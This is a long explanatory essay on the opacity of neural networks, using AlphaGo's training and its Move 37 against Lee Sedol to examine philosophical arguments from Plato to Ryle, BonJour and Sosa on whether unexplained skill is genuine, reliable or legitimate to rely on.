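# Skill that nobody can explain: the opacity of neural networks and of human experts

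## How a network learns a skill, and what about it is hidden

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a position in a board game, into an output through a very long series of simple sums. The results depend on adjustable numbers, often millions or billions of them. A training process sets these numbers, not a programmer. A program whose behaviour comes from numbers set this way, rather than from rules somebody wrote, is called a learned system.

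Learned systems play games, read medical scans and prove theorems, in some cases better than any person. The people who build them can rarely explain in ordinary terms why a system produced a given output, which is usually called opacity. Some writers conclude that a skill nobody can explain is not genuine skill, or that nobody has good reason to accept its use. Others answer that human experts cannot explain much of what they do either. Both positions depend on a claim about what is hidden inside a network, and that claim is easy to get wrong because in one sense nothing is hidden.

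AlphaGo, a program that the London company DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is a good worked example. It is old for the field, but DeepMind published the method in detail, and one of AlphaGo's moves became famous because expert onlookers could not at first make sense of it.

### Weights, error and small adjustments

A network is built from units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. A single unit can do very little, but Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a large enough stack of them, given suitable weights, can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. The difficulty is in finding those weights.

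Training finds the weights by repeated correction. Suppose a network is to judge Go positions on a scale from +1 (the player to move will win) to −1 (that player will lose). The training program feeds it a position from a finished game, and the network outputs 0.2. The player went on to win, so the right answer was 1 and the output was 0.8 too low. For each weight, the training program works out how much the output would change if that weight increased slightly. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that would have brought the output closer to 1. In symbols, with θ for a weight, v for the output and z for the true result, the change in θ is proportional to (z − v) × ∂v/∂θ, which is the error multiplied by the weight's influence on the output. The program then repeats the process with the next position. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver,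 Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes applying this rule to one part of AlphaGo for 50 million rounds, with 32 positions in each.

The rule for adjusting the weights is not specific to Go and would work just as well on house prices. Each round changes a great many weights at once, so what the network learns from one game is spread across them and mixed with what it learned from all the others. A 2016 feature in Scientific American contrasts this with ordinary computer memory, which stores each item in one block that a programmer can find.

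### How DeepMind trained AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind used two networks to narrow the search. The policy network gives a probability for each legal move, and the value network estimates who will win as a single number.

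Silver and colleagues first trained the policy network to imitate strong human players. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games those players had played on an online server, and over three weeks they adjusted the weights to raise the probability of the move the human had chosen. On positions not used in training, the best version predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier program.

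A copy of this network then played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself in a day. Training used only the result of each game, making the copy more likely to repeat its moves after a win and less likely after a loss. The copy eventually beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

The builders trained the value network last, and their first attempt failed. When they trained it on whole games, it memorised how those games had ended. Its average squared error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. They started again with 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. They found and fixed the fault by comparing error rates, without needing to examine the network's weights.

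During a game, the program uses the networks to guide a search. It explores possible continuations one at a time, starting from the position on the board. At each step, it adds a bonus to each move's average result in the continuations tried so far, and picks the move with the highest total. The bonus is proportional to the probability the policy network gives the move, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often. When a continuation reaches a position that is new to the search, the program scores it by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. It then uses that score to update the averages of the moves that led there. When time runs out, the program plays the move that the search visited most.

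The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, used an evaluation function that its makers had written by hand, and they could point to the part that dealt with a given feature of a position. AlphaGo's policy network instead has about 3.9 million weights, going by the layer sizes that DeepMind published. A typical weight might be the 0.03 by which a unit in the seventh layer multiplies the output of a unit in the sixth. No line of the program is an instruction to build influence in the centre. The builders did supply a little knowledge of the game through the input, such as whether a certain standard capturing sequence would work. This mattered less than one might expect, since the network still predicted 55.7 per cent of human moves when given only the stones and the move history.

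In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suggest why the strategy is so hard to extract. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet three rules in order of priority are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short recipe for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. If there is no short description of how to play Go well, then a network that does so probably has none either, and anyone following a summary brief enough to read would play badly. This is a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording allow that somebody may yet find an intermediate language for stating what a trained network does.

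### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four of them. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against one of the opponent's. ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, a ten-year retrospective, reports that observers first took the move for a mistake, that Lee needed 15 minutes to find a reply, and that the move proved decisive in AlphaGo's win. After the match Google, which owned AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's own 78th move in the fourth game, the only one he won, so humans can also play moves that rare.

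Google said only that the estimate was based on its data. The estimate most likely came from a policy network trained on human games, since such a network outputs the probability that a person would choose a given move. (The program that played Lee was a stronger successor to the published one, so the details may differ.) If the estimate did come from such a network, the program's choice needs explaining, because the search is supposed to favour moves with a high probability and this one had almost none.

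The search rule explains most of how the program came to choose a move with such a low starting probability. A tiny probability means a tiny bonus, so at first the search passes the move over. But the bonus grows as the search visits other moves, and eventually the search tries the neglected one. If the scores are high, their average replaces the bonus as the main reason to visit the move, and the search keeps returning to it. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, also infers that the move must have had a very high score to overcome its low starting probability. Bailey adds that the search is partly random, so the same trained program might not have played the same move if put in the same position again.

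This is a real explanation, and DeepMind could give one like it for any move AlphaGo made, but it stops at the value network and the playouts. The positions after the shoulder hit scored well, and for the value network's part of that score, the only available explanation was that the network's calculations produced it.

### What its builders could and could not explain

AlphaGo's developers could explain a good deal about it. They had written the training program and the search, and knew what each line was for. They could also measure how much each part contributed by removing it. On a rating scale where a 230-point lead means winning about 79 per cent of the time, AlphaGo on a single machine was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without the playouts, and to 1,517 when the policy network chose moves without any search.

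Silver and colleagues could also lay out the numbers behind a single decision. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, then the European champion, they printed the winning chances the value network gave to the leading moves, the probabilities from the policy network, the share of visits each move received, and the line of play the search expected. Fan Hui answered with a different move, but said afterwards that he preferred the one AlphaGo had predicted.

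The designers could only guess at the answers to some questions about their design. In their measurements, the network trained to imitate human players worked better inside the search than the stronger network trained on self-play, "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves".

Lillicrap, who had worked on AlphaGo, and Kording could not explain how the program got from the position to the number. Three years after the match, they wrote that, beyond gesturing at the weights and the elementary operations, they could not say "how it chooses one Go move over another", and that nobody they knew felt able to either. Google's *AlphaGo’s next move* described a teaching tool that DeepMind planned in 2017, which would give players the program's analysis of Go positions. The tool would not obviously have made AlphaGo's choices easier to explain, because such an analysis can show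 which moves score well without showing why.

An editorial in *Nature*, which Reason quoted at the time, compared AlphaGo with an ordinary computer that tells an engineer where to put a rivet in an aircraft wing. The engineer can look inside the ordinary computer and examine the calculation, whereas with AlphaGo "a human can hardly check its working". The comparison is partly right, because DeepMind could look inside AlphaGo whenever it liked but would find several million numbers. The editorial also described AlphaGo's moves as invariably correct, which was untrue even then, since Fan Hui had won two of the five informal games. People could and did still check the program by its results.

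### Opacity to whom, and of what

Most of the literature starts from a definition that predates AlphaGo and concerned computer simulations in science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if and only if the person does not know some epistemically relevant element of the process at that time. ("Epistemically" means "as regards knowledge".) Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so anyone who calls a network opaque has to say to whom and when. For example, AlphaGo's search was opaque to nearly everyone who watched the match on television, but not to the engineers who wrote it.

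The weak point is the word "relevant". *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) takes up a later version by Durán and Formanek that specifies the steps of a justification, so that a process is opaque to a person who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of them. But a person can have access to a network's steps without being able to survey them. AlphaGo's builders had access to everything, and could read every weight and, given enough years, repeat by hand every multiplication behind an evaluation. Duede therefore says that a network is fully transparent in a plainly mathematical sense. Yet the builders could not take in the steps as a whole and see what they amounted to. With networks, then, people lack understanding, and giving them more files does not provide it.

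For other people, the problem is access. In a much-cited 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. A rival firm that had the *Nature* paper but not the trained weights would face secrecy, which DeepMind could end by sending a file. A Go professional with no mathematics would learn nothing from the file, though a few years of study might help. The builders had both the file and the mathematical training, but they still could not follow millions of interacting numbers, because a person can follow only a handful of steps at once. Only this third source is specific to learned systems and other very complex programs, and the argument about genuine skill depends on it. Müller similarly distinguishes systems that their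 users do not understand from systems that their analysts do not understand, and he adds a third category for systems that analysts could not possibly understand. AlphaGo in 2016 clearly belonged in the second category. That it belonged in the third is a much stronger claim, and nothing in the AlphaGo record settles it.

In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person can fail to know about a program: the algorithm, meaning the general rules that lead from input to output; the structure, meaning how the code carries out that algorithm; and the run, meaning what happened on a particular occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. The algorithm of AlphaGo's search fits into a few equations, and the people who wrote the code knew how it carried them out. But nobody knew which algorithm training had produced in AlphaGo's two networks, so nobody could say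 how the weights carried it out. Duede draws this conclusion for deep networks in general.

Anyone with the weights can recompute a single evaluation exactly, but a whole search is harder to repeat. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui spread its search over 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors, which ran asynchronously, and it rotated or mirrored the board at random before each evaluation. An exact replay would need a log of the random choices and the timing, which makes it tedious but not mysterious.

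Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, draws a different distinction. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. It is training-opaque when they cannot explain, in general, how its training data produced its weights. A decision tree, which is a program that asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. If it had a million questions, nobody could hold its logic in mind, but each number in it would still be a simple statistic of the data that a person could compute by hand. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, but not training-opaque.

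A network is trained in small steps, and the effect of each step depends on where the earlier ones left the weights. Søgaard notes that different examples will shape two networks trained on the same data if they start from different random points, or if they start from the same point but see the data in a different order. AlphaGo's training had another source of chance. Fifty graphics processors computed the updates to its policy network in parallel, and the builders discarded any update that arrived more than 100 steps late, so the final weights depended in part on which machines happened to be slow.

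I think Søgaard's claim is compatible with Lillicrap and Kording's view that the training is the part we do understand, because the two are about different things. Lillicrap and Kording mean the training recipe, which fits on a few screens of code and can be learned by students in a term. Søgaard means the path from these particular games to these particular weights, which no one can usefully retrace.

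### Three things one may want explained

Someone who asks for an explanation of AlphaGo may be asking about a single output, its general method, or how training produced that method. Much of the disagreement over opacity comes from confusing these three questions.

"Why did it play move 37?" is about a single output. DeepMind could answer the part about the search, using visit counts and scores. "What does it look for in a position?" is about the general method, and a good answer would let a player predict how AlphaGo would judge new positions. The strictest answer is a mechanistic explanation, which describes the steps inside the system that turn an input into an output. Investigators test such an explanation by intervening on those steps. Nobody had one for AlphaGo in 2016, though researchers have since worked out parts of some other networks. "Why does it judge positions that way?" may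 be about the training, in which case the answer would identify which human games, or which stretches of self-play, changed the weights in ways that made the network favour a shoulder hit.

In Søgaard's example, a doctor asked about a cancer diagnosis may point to a patch on the scan, or may say that earlier patients with the same symptoms turned out to have cancer. The first explanation uses evidence from the case at hand, while the second relies on the doctor's past cases. A patient could accept the second explanation without learning anything about the scan.

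An answer to one of these three questions rarely answers another. The scores behind move 37 do not reveal a method. The training recipe explains why the weights should win games, since training kept whatever led to wins, but not what the weights do. An explanation of why a move succeeds answers none of the three questions. Fan Hui, who was advising the AlphaGo team by the time of the Seoul match, was puzzled by the shoulder hit for about ten seconds and then saw how it worked together with the black stones already on the board. He was explaining the move as an onlooker, and his explanation could be entirely right about the board even if nothing inside AlphaGo corresponds to it.

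## The argument that a skill without an account is not genuine

Fan Hui could explain why the shoulder hit worked, but AlphaGo could not. Some philosophers think real skill requires an account, meaning a statement of why the skill's actions succeed. On their view, AlphaGo succeeded without real skill. This requirement is much older than computers and was first applied to cooks and public speakers.

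### Plato and Aristotle on knowing why

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, asks Socrates what kind of art rhetoric is. Socrates answers that rhetoric, like cookery, is a knack rather than an art. He objects that cookery aims at what is pleasant and ignores what is best for the body, and that it "has no account to give of the real nature of the things it applies" (W. R. M. Lamb's translation). Medicine aims at what is best for the body and can give such an account. Yet Socrates expects that if a doctor had to compete with a cook before an audience of boys over which foods are wholesome, the doctor would starve.

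Socrates returns to the comparison later in the dialogue, in a passage from *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 3* (1925). He says that doctors have studied the patient's nature and the causes of their own procedures, while cooks rely on routine and a memory of what usually happens. His description of cooks would also fit a program trained on past examples quite well. Cooks do succeed, since people enjoy their food, and Socrates does not deny this when he refuses to call cookery an art.

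One of his two complaints can apply without the other. AlphaGo was trained to win, which is the point of Go, so only the missing account counts against it. Both complaints might apply to a program trained to keep people watching videos. The requirement of an account is Plato's own thesis, not simply part of what Greeks meant by *techne* (translated as art or craft), so it needs an argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, Xenophon, who also wrote dialogues featuring Socrates, has him count cooking as a craft alongside medicine and carpentry, and bases such skills on diligence and training.

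The *Ion*, also on Perseus, applies a different test, which is whether a person can judge everyone who practises an art. Ion is a rhapsode, a professional who recites poetry and comments on it, and he has just won first prize at a festival. He has plenty to say about Homer but dozes off when anyone discusses another poet. Socrates concludes that Ion does not speak from art. Poets mostly write about the same things, so someone who had mastered the art of poetry could judge all of them, just as anyone who can judge Polygnotus's paintings can judge other painters' work. Socrates later gets Ion to admit that a charioteer would be a better judge of Homer's lines on chariot-racing.

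Ion speaks fluently about Homer, but he fails Socrates' test because he can't do the same for other poets. One could give the same test of range to a machine that never speaks. Ion might have replied that Homer was his whole task, and anyone who tests for range must indeed first decide how wide the task is.

Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation) considers what an account adds to an opinion that is already correct. Socrates says that a man who has never been to Larissa but has a correct opinion about the way will guide travellers as well as a man who knows the road, for as long as he keeps that opinion. But he may lose it. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless somebody fastened them, and says that reasoning about causes fastens an opinion. The account therefore keeps the guide from losing an opinion that was already correct. A trained network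 has the opposite problem, because its weights stay as training left them while the conditions it learned from may change.

Aristotle, in the *Metaphysics*, concedes even more to practice. He describes experience as knowing that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many other individuals when they had a certain disease, and art as judging that it helps everyone of a certain constitution who has that disease. (*Notes on Aristotle's Metaphysics A1-2*, a set of university notes, suggests "pattern recognition" as the nearest modern term for his "experience".) He says experienced people succeed more in practice than people who have only theory, since a doctor has to cure Callias and not mankind. He still calls those who know the causes wiser, and takes their ability to teach as a sign of this. Manual workers, he says, act without knowing what they do, as fire burns, while the master-worker who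 directs them knows the causes.

The ability to teach is an awkward sign of genuine skill when applied to a learned system. AlphaGo could not explain a move to a pupil, but anyone with its files could copy its whole skill to another computer, which no human master can do for an apprentice.

### The complaint about machines

The modern writers who come closest to Plato differ in their complaints. In *One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine*, Strogatz (2018) wrote about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, then the champion chess program, it won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

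Strogatz, a mathematician, thinks this skill is genuine. He believes that AlphaZero discovered the principles of chess for itself, and that it was the older programs that had no real understanding. Plato's test would rank them the other way, because Stockfish's programmers had written principles such as king safety and pawn structure into it by hand and so could give an account. Stockfish nevertheless lost to AlphaZero. Strogatz is frustrated that AlphaZero cannot share what it found. He argues that people do not know whether to trust such programs because they do not know why the programs work, and that people want insight as well as answers.

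Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, went further the same year in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay he wrote for The Atlantic after hearing a talk about a Go program. He feared that artificial intelligence would reach its goals without being able to explain its reasons, and that people would lose the habit of testing claims by reason. He also doubted that these machines think in the sense people have known, and thought they memorise and compute on an unprecedented scale. "Memorise" is a doubtful description of AlphaGo, since DeepMind replaced the value network that had memorised.

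Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull attacked language models in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times in March 2023. They give the example of a person holding an apple, who can describe what happens when they let go and predict that it will happen again. To explain the fall, the person must add that any such object would fall, and that it falls because of gravity. Chomsky and his co-authors take this ability to say what could and could not happen, and why, as the mark of true intelligence, and they hold that programs built to find correlations lack it. Since a language model can write the sentence about gravity, they must also claim that it does so without grasping what could not be otherwise.

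In Chomsky's apple example, the explanation concerns apples, not the brain of the person who gives it. Plato's doctor likewise explains the body and the treatment. Neither example requires a mechanistic explanation of the performer, so examining a network's internal workings would not automatically provide the kind of account that Plato or Chomsky wanted.

### Whose account?

Skill is genuine if success comes from a capacity that responds to what matters in the task, and if the success lasts when conditions change within the task's range. That definition does not mention explanation, so anyone who thinks an unexplained skill cannot be genuine needs a premise to connect the two. With the premise in place, the argument runs:

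1. Genuine skill requires an account of why it succeeds.
2. Nobody can give such an account of a strategy that a network has learned.
3. So the strategy is not genuine skill.

The conclusion follows if "account" means the same thing in both premises. But changing who is supposed to have the account makes one premise more plausible and the other less.

If the performer must have the account, the second premise is easy to accept for AlphaGo, which produced moves and no words, but the first premise disqualifies a great many people. In *Deep Learning and Knowledge*, Gillies (2024) quotes the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle on the wit who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but can cite no recipe for either. Gillies adds that when engineers in the 1970s asked experts for the rules behind their work, so that they could program those rules into computers, the experts often had none to offer. Experiments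 are needed to determine how far such tacit knowledge extends, but few people would deny in advance that the wit has a genuine skill.

If the builder must have the account, the requirement makes sense for a bridge or an aircraft wing, but people have no builders. Parents come closest, and they usually cannot state the grammar they pass on when they teach a child to speak. One could restrict the premise to machines because manufacturers should answer for what they sell. That is a sensible view of responsibility, but it is irrelevant to whether the machine plays well.

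A defender of the argument might accept an account from anyone, not only from whoever has the skill. Most human skills would then count as genuine, since linguists, for example, can explain some of what speakers do. But whether a skill was genuine would depend on the progress of research. If someone published a complete explanation of AlphaGo's play tomorrow, its games in Seoul would count as skilful only from then on, a decade after the match.

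A defender can avoid this odd result by requiring only that an account exist, whether or not anyone has found it. This is the most believable version of the first premise, because success that is not luck presumably has some explanation. But it makes the argument invalid, because the second premise is only that nobody can give an account, and one may exist anyway. Lillicrap and Kording's conjecture would not fix this, since it rules out only a short description of good Go play.

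Even as a claim about what people can say, the second premise is too broad. Fan Hui gave an account of one move within seconds. Players can often explain a machine's move once they have seen it, because the reasons it works can be found in the position on the board, but they cannot turn those explanations into a general method for finding such moves.

### Ryle's regress and the reply to it

Ryle argued more generally against the idea that skill needs a theory behind it, in his lecture *Knowing How and Knowing That*, published in 1946, and again in *The Concept of Mind* in 1949. He rejected the belief that acting intelligently means first considering a truth about how to act and then acting on it.

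Suppose a chess player's decision to castle is intelligent only if the player first considers a suitable maxim, such as "get the king to safety early". Considering maxims can also be done well or stupidly. The player has to pick the relevant one out of dozens, at the right moment, and see how it applies to this position. So if intelligent action always requires prior consideration, the player must first consider a truth about how to choose maxims, and must do that intelligently too, which requires considering yet another truth. This sequence never ends, so nobody could ever make an intelligent move. People do play chess intelligently, so at some point they must act intelligently without consulting a theory.

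The regress argument refutes a claim about what happens before each action, but Plato's claim was that a skilled person has an account to give. The doctor in the *Gorgias* might give his only when somebody asks. Explaining is also a skill, so on Plato's view a person who explains well needs an account of explanation, and so on. This second regress is less clearly impossible, because it adds to what the person must be able to do, not to what the person must finish before acting. It might also end, since a single good theory of explanation might cover its own case.

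Two other points of Ryle's count more strongly against Plato. The first is that having an account is not enough for skill. Ryle imagined a strong chess player who tells a weak one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The weak player learns to recite them but still plays badly. The second is that skill generally comes before the account. In a passage that Gillies quotes, Ryle says that people extract the principles of fishing, cooking and reasoning from the practice of those who already know how to do them, "Hence Izaak Walton, Mrs. Beeton and Aristotle." If genuine skill required an account, the first anglers would have had no genuine skill, and Walton would have drawn the principles of angling from people who could not really fish.

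In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson defend the view that knowing how to do something is knowing a truth. In reply to the regress, they argue that Ryle needs two assumptions that are not both true. The first is that whatever a person does draws on knowing how to do it. This holds only for intentional actions, since nobody needs to know how to digest food. The second is that using knowledge always involves considering it. In Carl Ginet's example, someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, usually without putting the thought into words or attending to it. If that counts as considering, then considering is not always intentional, so it need not draw on further know-how, and the regress never starts.

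This does little to help the first premise, even though skill now involves knowing a truth. On Stanley and Williamson's analysis, a woman knows how to ride a bicycle if she knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must also think of that way in a practical mode, which is tied to her dispositions to move and balance. She may be able to express this truth only by riding and saying "like this", and an onlooker would learn very little from the words.

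Knowing that *w* works also falls short of what Plato asked for, which was knowledge of the cause. His cook could know that this is a way to thicken a sauce without being able to say why it thickens. So even on the theory most favorable to the idea that skill is knowledge of truths, the performer need not be able to state the truth she knows, and that truth need not explain anything.

An objector could still use the theory against AlphaGo by arguing that a program has no beliefs, so it knows no truths and therefore has no know-how. That argument is about minds, and it would be equally strong if engineers could fully explain every weight.

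### Real, reliable, entitled to decide

People who reject an unexplained skill may mean that the skill is not real, that nobody is justified in relying on it, or that nobody has the right to use it to make decisions about people. Chomsky and his co-authors are concerned with the first objection, Strogatz mostly with the second, and Kissinger with both. The second and third are about legitimacy, which depends on whether users, or the people affected, have good reason to accept the use of the skill.

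Whether a skill is genuine and whether others should rely on it are separate questions. A skilled surgeon may arrive in a strange town without credentials, and patients there would have no reason to let her operate. A barometer has no skill, but it is reasonable to take an umbrella when its reading falls. A detective who had never named the wrong culprit still could not send anyone to prison on that record alone. Showing that AlphaGo had genuine skill at Go would not settle whether a hospital should trust a network that reads scans, or whether an employer may let a network reject applicants.

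### Norman the clairvoyant

On reliance, philosophers most often discuss a case that Laurence BonJour invented in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power, and none that he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that Norman's belief is not justified, because from Norman's point of view it is an accident that he is right.

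BonJour aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Reliabilism explains why people were justified in trusting their eyes before anyone understood optics. But in its simplest form it also implies that Norman's belief is justified, and most readers think it isn't. Alvin Goldman, who had given the theory its standard statement in 1979, later answered that Norman should have been suspicious of his belief. A person who finds that he has a conviction he can't explain has reason to doubt it, and that reason undermines the belief even when the process behind it is reliable.

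A hospital that installed an untested network and acted on its diagnoses would be in Norman's position, even if the network was excellent. But Norman could easily fix his problem by writing down his next 300 convictions and checking each one. If all 300 are true, he can be 95 per cent confident that his error rate is below about 1 per cent, because at a 1 per cent error rate he would get through 300 checks without a mistake only about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). He would then have a reason of his own for trusting the next conviction, which is what BonJour said he lacked, even though he would still have no idea how clairvoyance works. The example therefore supports asking for a track record but not for an explanation.

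In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek develop computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher is justified in believing the result of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process. They list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks that the program solves its equations correctly and matches known data, tests of whether the result holds when the assumptions change, the history of similar methods, and the judgement of experts. A researcher can gather all four without being able to follow every step of the calculation.

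They had scientific simulations in mind, and some of this evidence is weaker for a network. A climate simulation starts from equations that physicists have good reason to believe, but nobody wrote down equations for what a diagnostic network should compute, so confidence in the network depends more on its past results. Duede grants that success on fresh test cases supports such confidence, but says it usually falls short of the standard of justification in most disciplines. He limits the worry to cases where the output is itself the claim that needs defending, such as a diagnosis. When scientists use a network only to suggest a hypothesis and then establish it by other means, the network's opacity does not undermine the result.

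The calculation for Norman depends on the next case resembling the ones he checked, and the lack of an account can be a serious problem when it doesn't. Gillies takes an example from Leibniz. Every people known to the ancients had seen day turn to night within 24 hours for as long as anyone could remember. The rule fails on Nova Zembla, in the Arctic. More observations from Greece and Rome would never have revealed this, but astronomy explains both why the rule holds and where it fails.

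Gillies also reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's analysis of Deep Patient, a network that predicted future illnesses from medical records more accurately than its competitors. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its makers hypothesized that because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, the frequency of testing did not distinguish the people who would develop it. This suggests that for other diseases the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. If so, a change in a hospital's testing policy could make the predictions less accurate even if its patients' health stayed the same, and nobody could foresee this from the network's past accuracy alone.

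### Seventy-two years of aspirin

For most of its history, medicine has relied on treatments that worked even though nobody could explain why. Alex John London centres his case on this history in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that doctors should care more about whether careful trials have shown a system to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Aspirin is one of his examples of such a treatment.

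In 1763 Edward Stone, an English clergyman, reported to the Royal Society that powdered willow bark had relieved about fifty people with fevers. He reasoned that willows grow in damp places, where fevers were common, and that remedies tend to lie near the causes of disease. His explanation was wrong, but the remedy worked because the bark contains a chemical relative of aspirin. Felix Hoffmann, a chemist at Bayer, made a pure form of aspirin in 1897, and the company began selling it in 1899. Doctors prescribed it for pain, fever and rheumatism for 72 years before anyone knew how it worked, and it was as effective then as it was after 1971, when John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in all three conditions.

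Prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining, so Vane's discovery explained why aspirin irritates it. The discovery also helped researchers work out why small doses make blood less likely to clot. But in the 1940s Lawrence Craven, a Californian doctor, was already giving patients aspirin to prevent heart attacks, after noticing that it made people bleed. The mechanism also did not reveal the drug's worst danger to children, Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness. Investigators linked aspirin to the syndrome in the early 1980s by comparing children who had it with children who did not.

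A good account can also mislead. Irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death after a heart attack, so doctors in the 1980s had good reason to prescribe drugs that suppress them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died, against 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. Cases like this make London unwilling to prefer a plausible explanation to a tested result.

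The comparison with aspirin has limits. A tablet from 1970 contained the same molecule as one from 1899, and it acted on bodies that had hardly changed. A developer may retrain a network every few months, and a hospital may buy new scanners or start to see different patients. Each change makes the network's past results weaker evidence of how it will perform. London's argument therefore justifies relying on a system for the use in which it was tested, as long as conditions stay the same. And because aspirin has no skill, its history cannot help to decide whether a network's skill is real.

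### Decisions about people

In 2021, Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma argued that reliability can justify a doctor in believing what an opaque medical system reports, but is not enough to justify acting on it, because a patient may have claims that accuracy does not satisfy. Plato noticed something similar in the *Laws*, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, contrasts a slave doctor, who treats by experience and explains nothing, with a doctor of free men, who explains the treatment to win his patients' cooperation. The slave doctor laughs at the other for acting as if he wanted to turn his patients into doctors. Even if the two cured equally often, a free patient might reasonably object to being treated without an explanation.

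Gillies accepts that networks know how to do things, such as play Go and recognise images, and he thinks this often justifies using them. But he objects to using them where someone must give a rationale. One of his examples is a network trained on a company's past appointments. It might learn very accurately who used to get the job, including any preference for one race or sex. If a rejected candidate went to court, nobody could defend the decision.

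His other example is a judge, who must publish reasons that an appeal court can examine. Those reasons concern the law and the evidence, not how the judge's brain arrived at the verdict, and the appeal court does not ask for an account of that process.

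## Telling real skill from luck, memorised answers and tricks

If a person or a machine can have a skill without being able to explain it, observers need another way to recognise it. Counting correct answers is not enough, because a performer can also answer correctly by luck, by memorising the answers, or by using a clue unrelated to the task.

### Success because of competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa defines skilled success without mentioning explanation. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he uses the example of an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because the archer shot skilfully. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose a good archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back. The arrow hits the target, but only because of the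 second gust.

Sosa's main interest is knowledge, which he treats as apt belief, but one can judge any performance this way. He also ties competence to suitable conditions, so an archer who misses in the dark or in a gale may still be a good one.

These two ideas are the basis for defining genuine skill as the capacity to respond to what matters in a task, across the task's range. An archer has to respond to distance and wind, among other things, and the task's range might be any target within 70 metres in daylight. Someone who can hit the target only from one marked spot on one field does not have that skill.

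The tester has to fix the range of cases before the test. Otherwise a defender can shrink it after every failure until it contains only the cases the performer got right, as Ion could have done with Homer. Under this definition, skill also comes in degrees, since a performer may respond to most of what matters and miss the rest.

### Luck

Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right (½¹⁰), so on average one of them will. Someone who met only that person might suspect a gift. If the winner then guesses another ten tosses, the chance of a second perfect run by luck is again 1 in 1,024. An observer can therefore rule out luck with a few more tosses after picking the winner, but not by searching old results for one.

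Developers of learned systems face the same problem. If they train many versions of a network and keep the one with the best test score, they have selected partly for luck, and they need to test that version on new cases to find out how good it is.

Short matches also leave room for luck. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one, but if the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19 per cent chance of winning at least four of the five games. The result was therefore weaker evidence of greater skill than it seemed. Luck was no longer a serious explanation by early 2017, when a later version won 60 online games in a row against professionals.

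### Stored answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed all the sensible conversations that could take place in an hour of typing. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would converse as well as its programmers could, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. In Sosa's terms, the competence behind its good replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.

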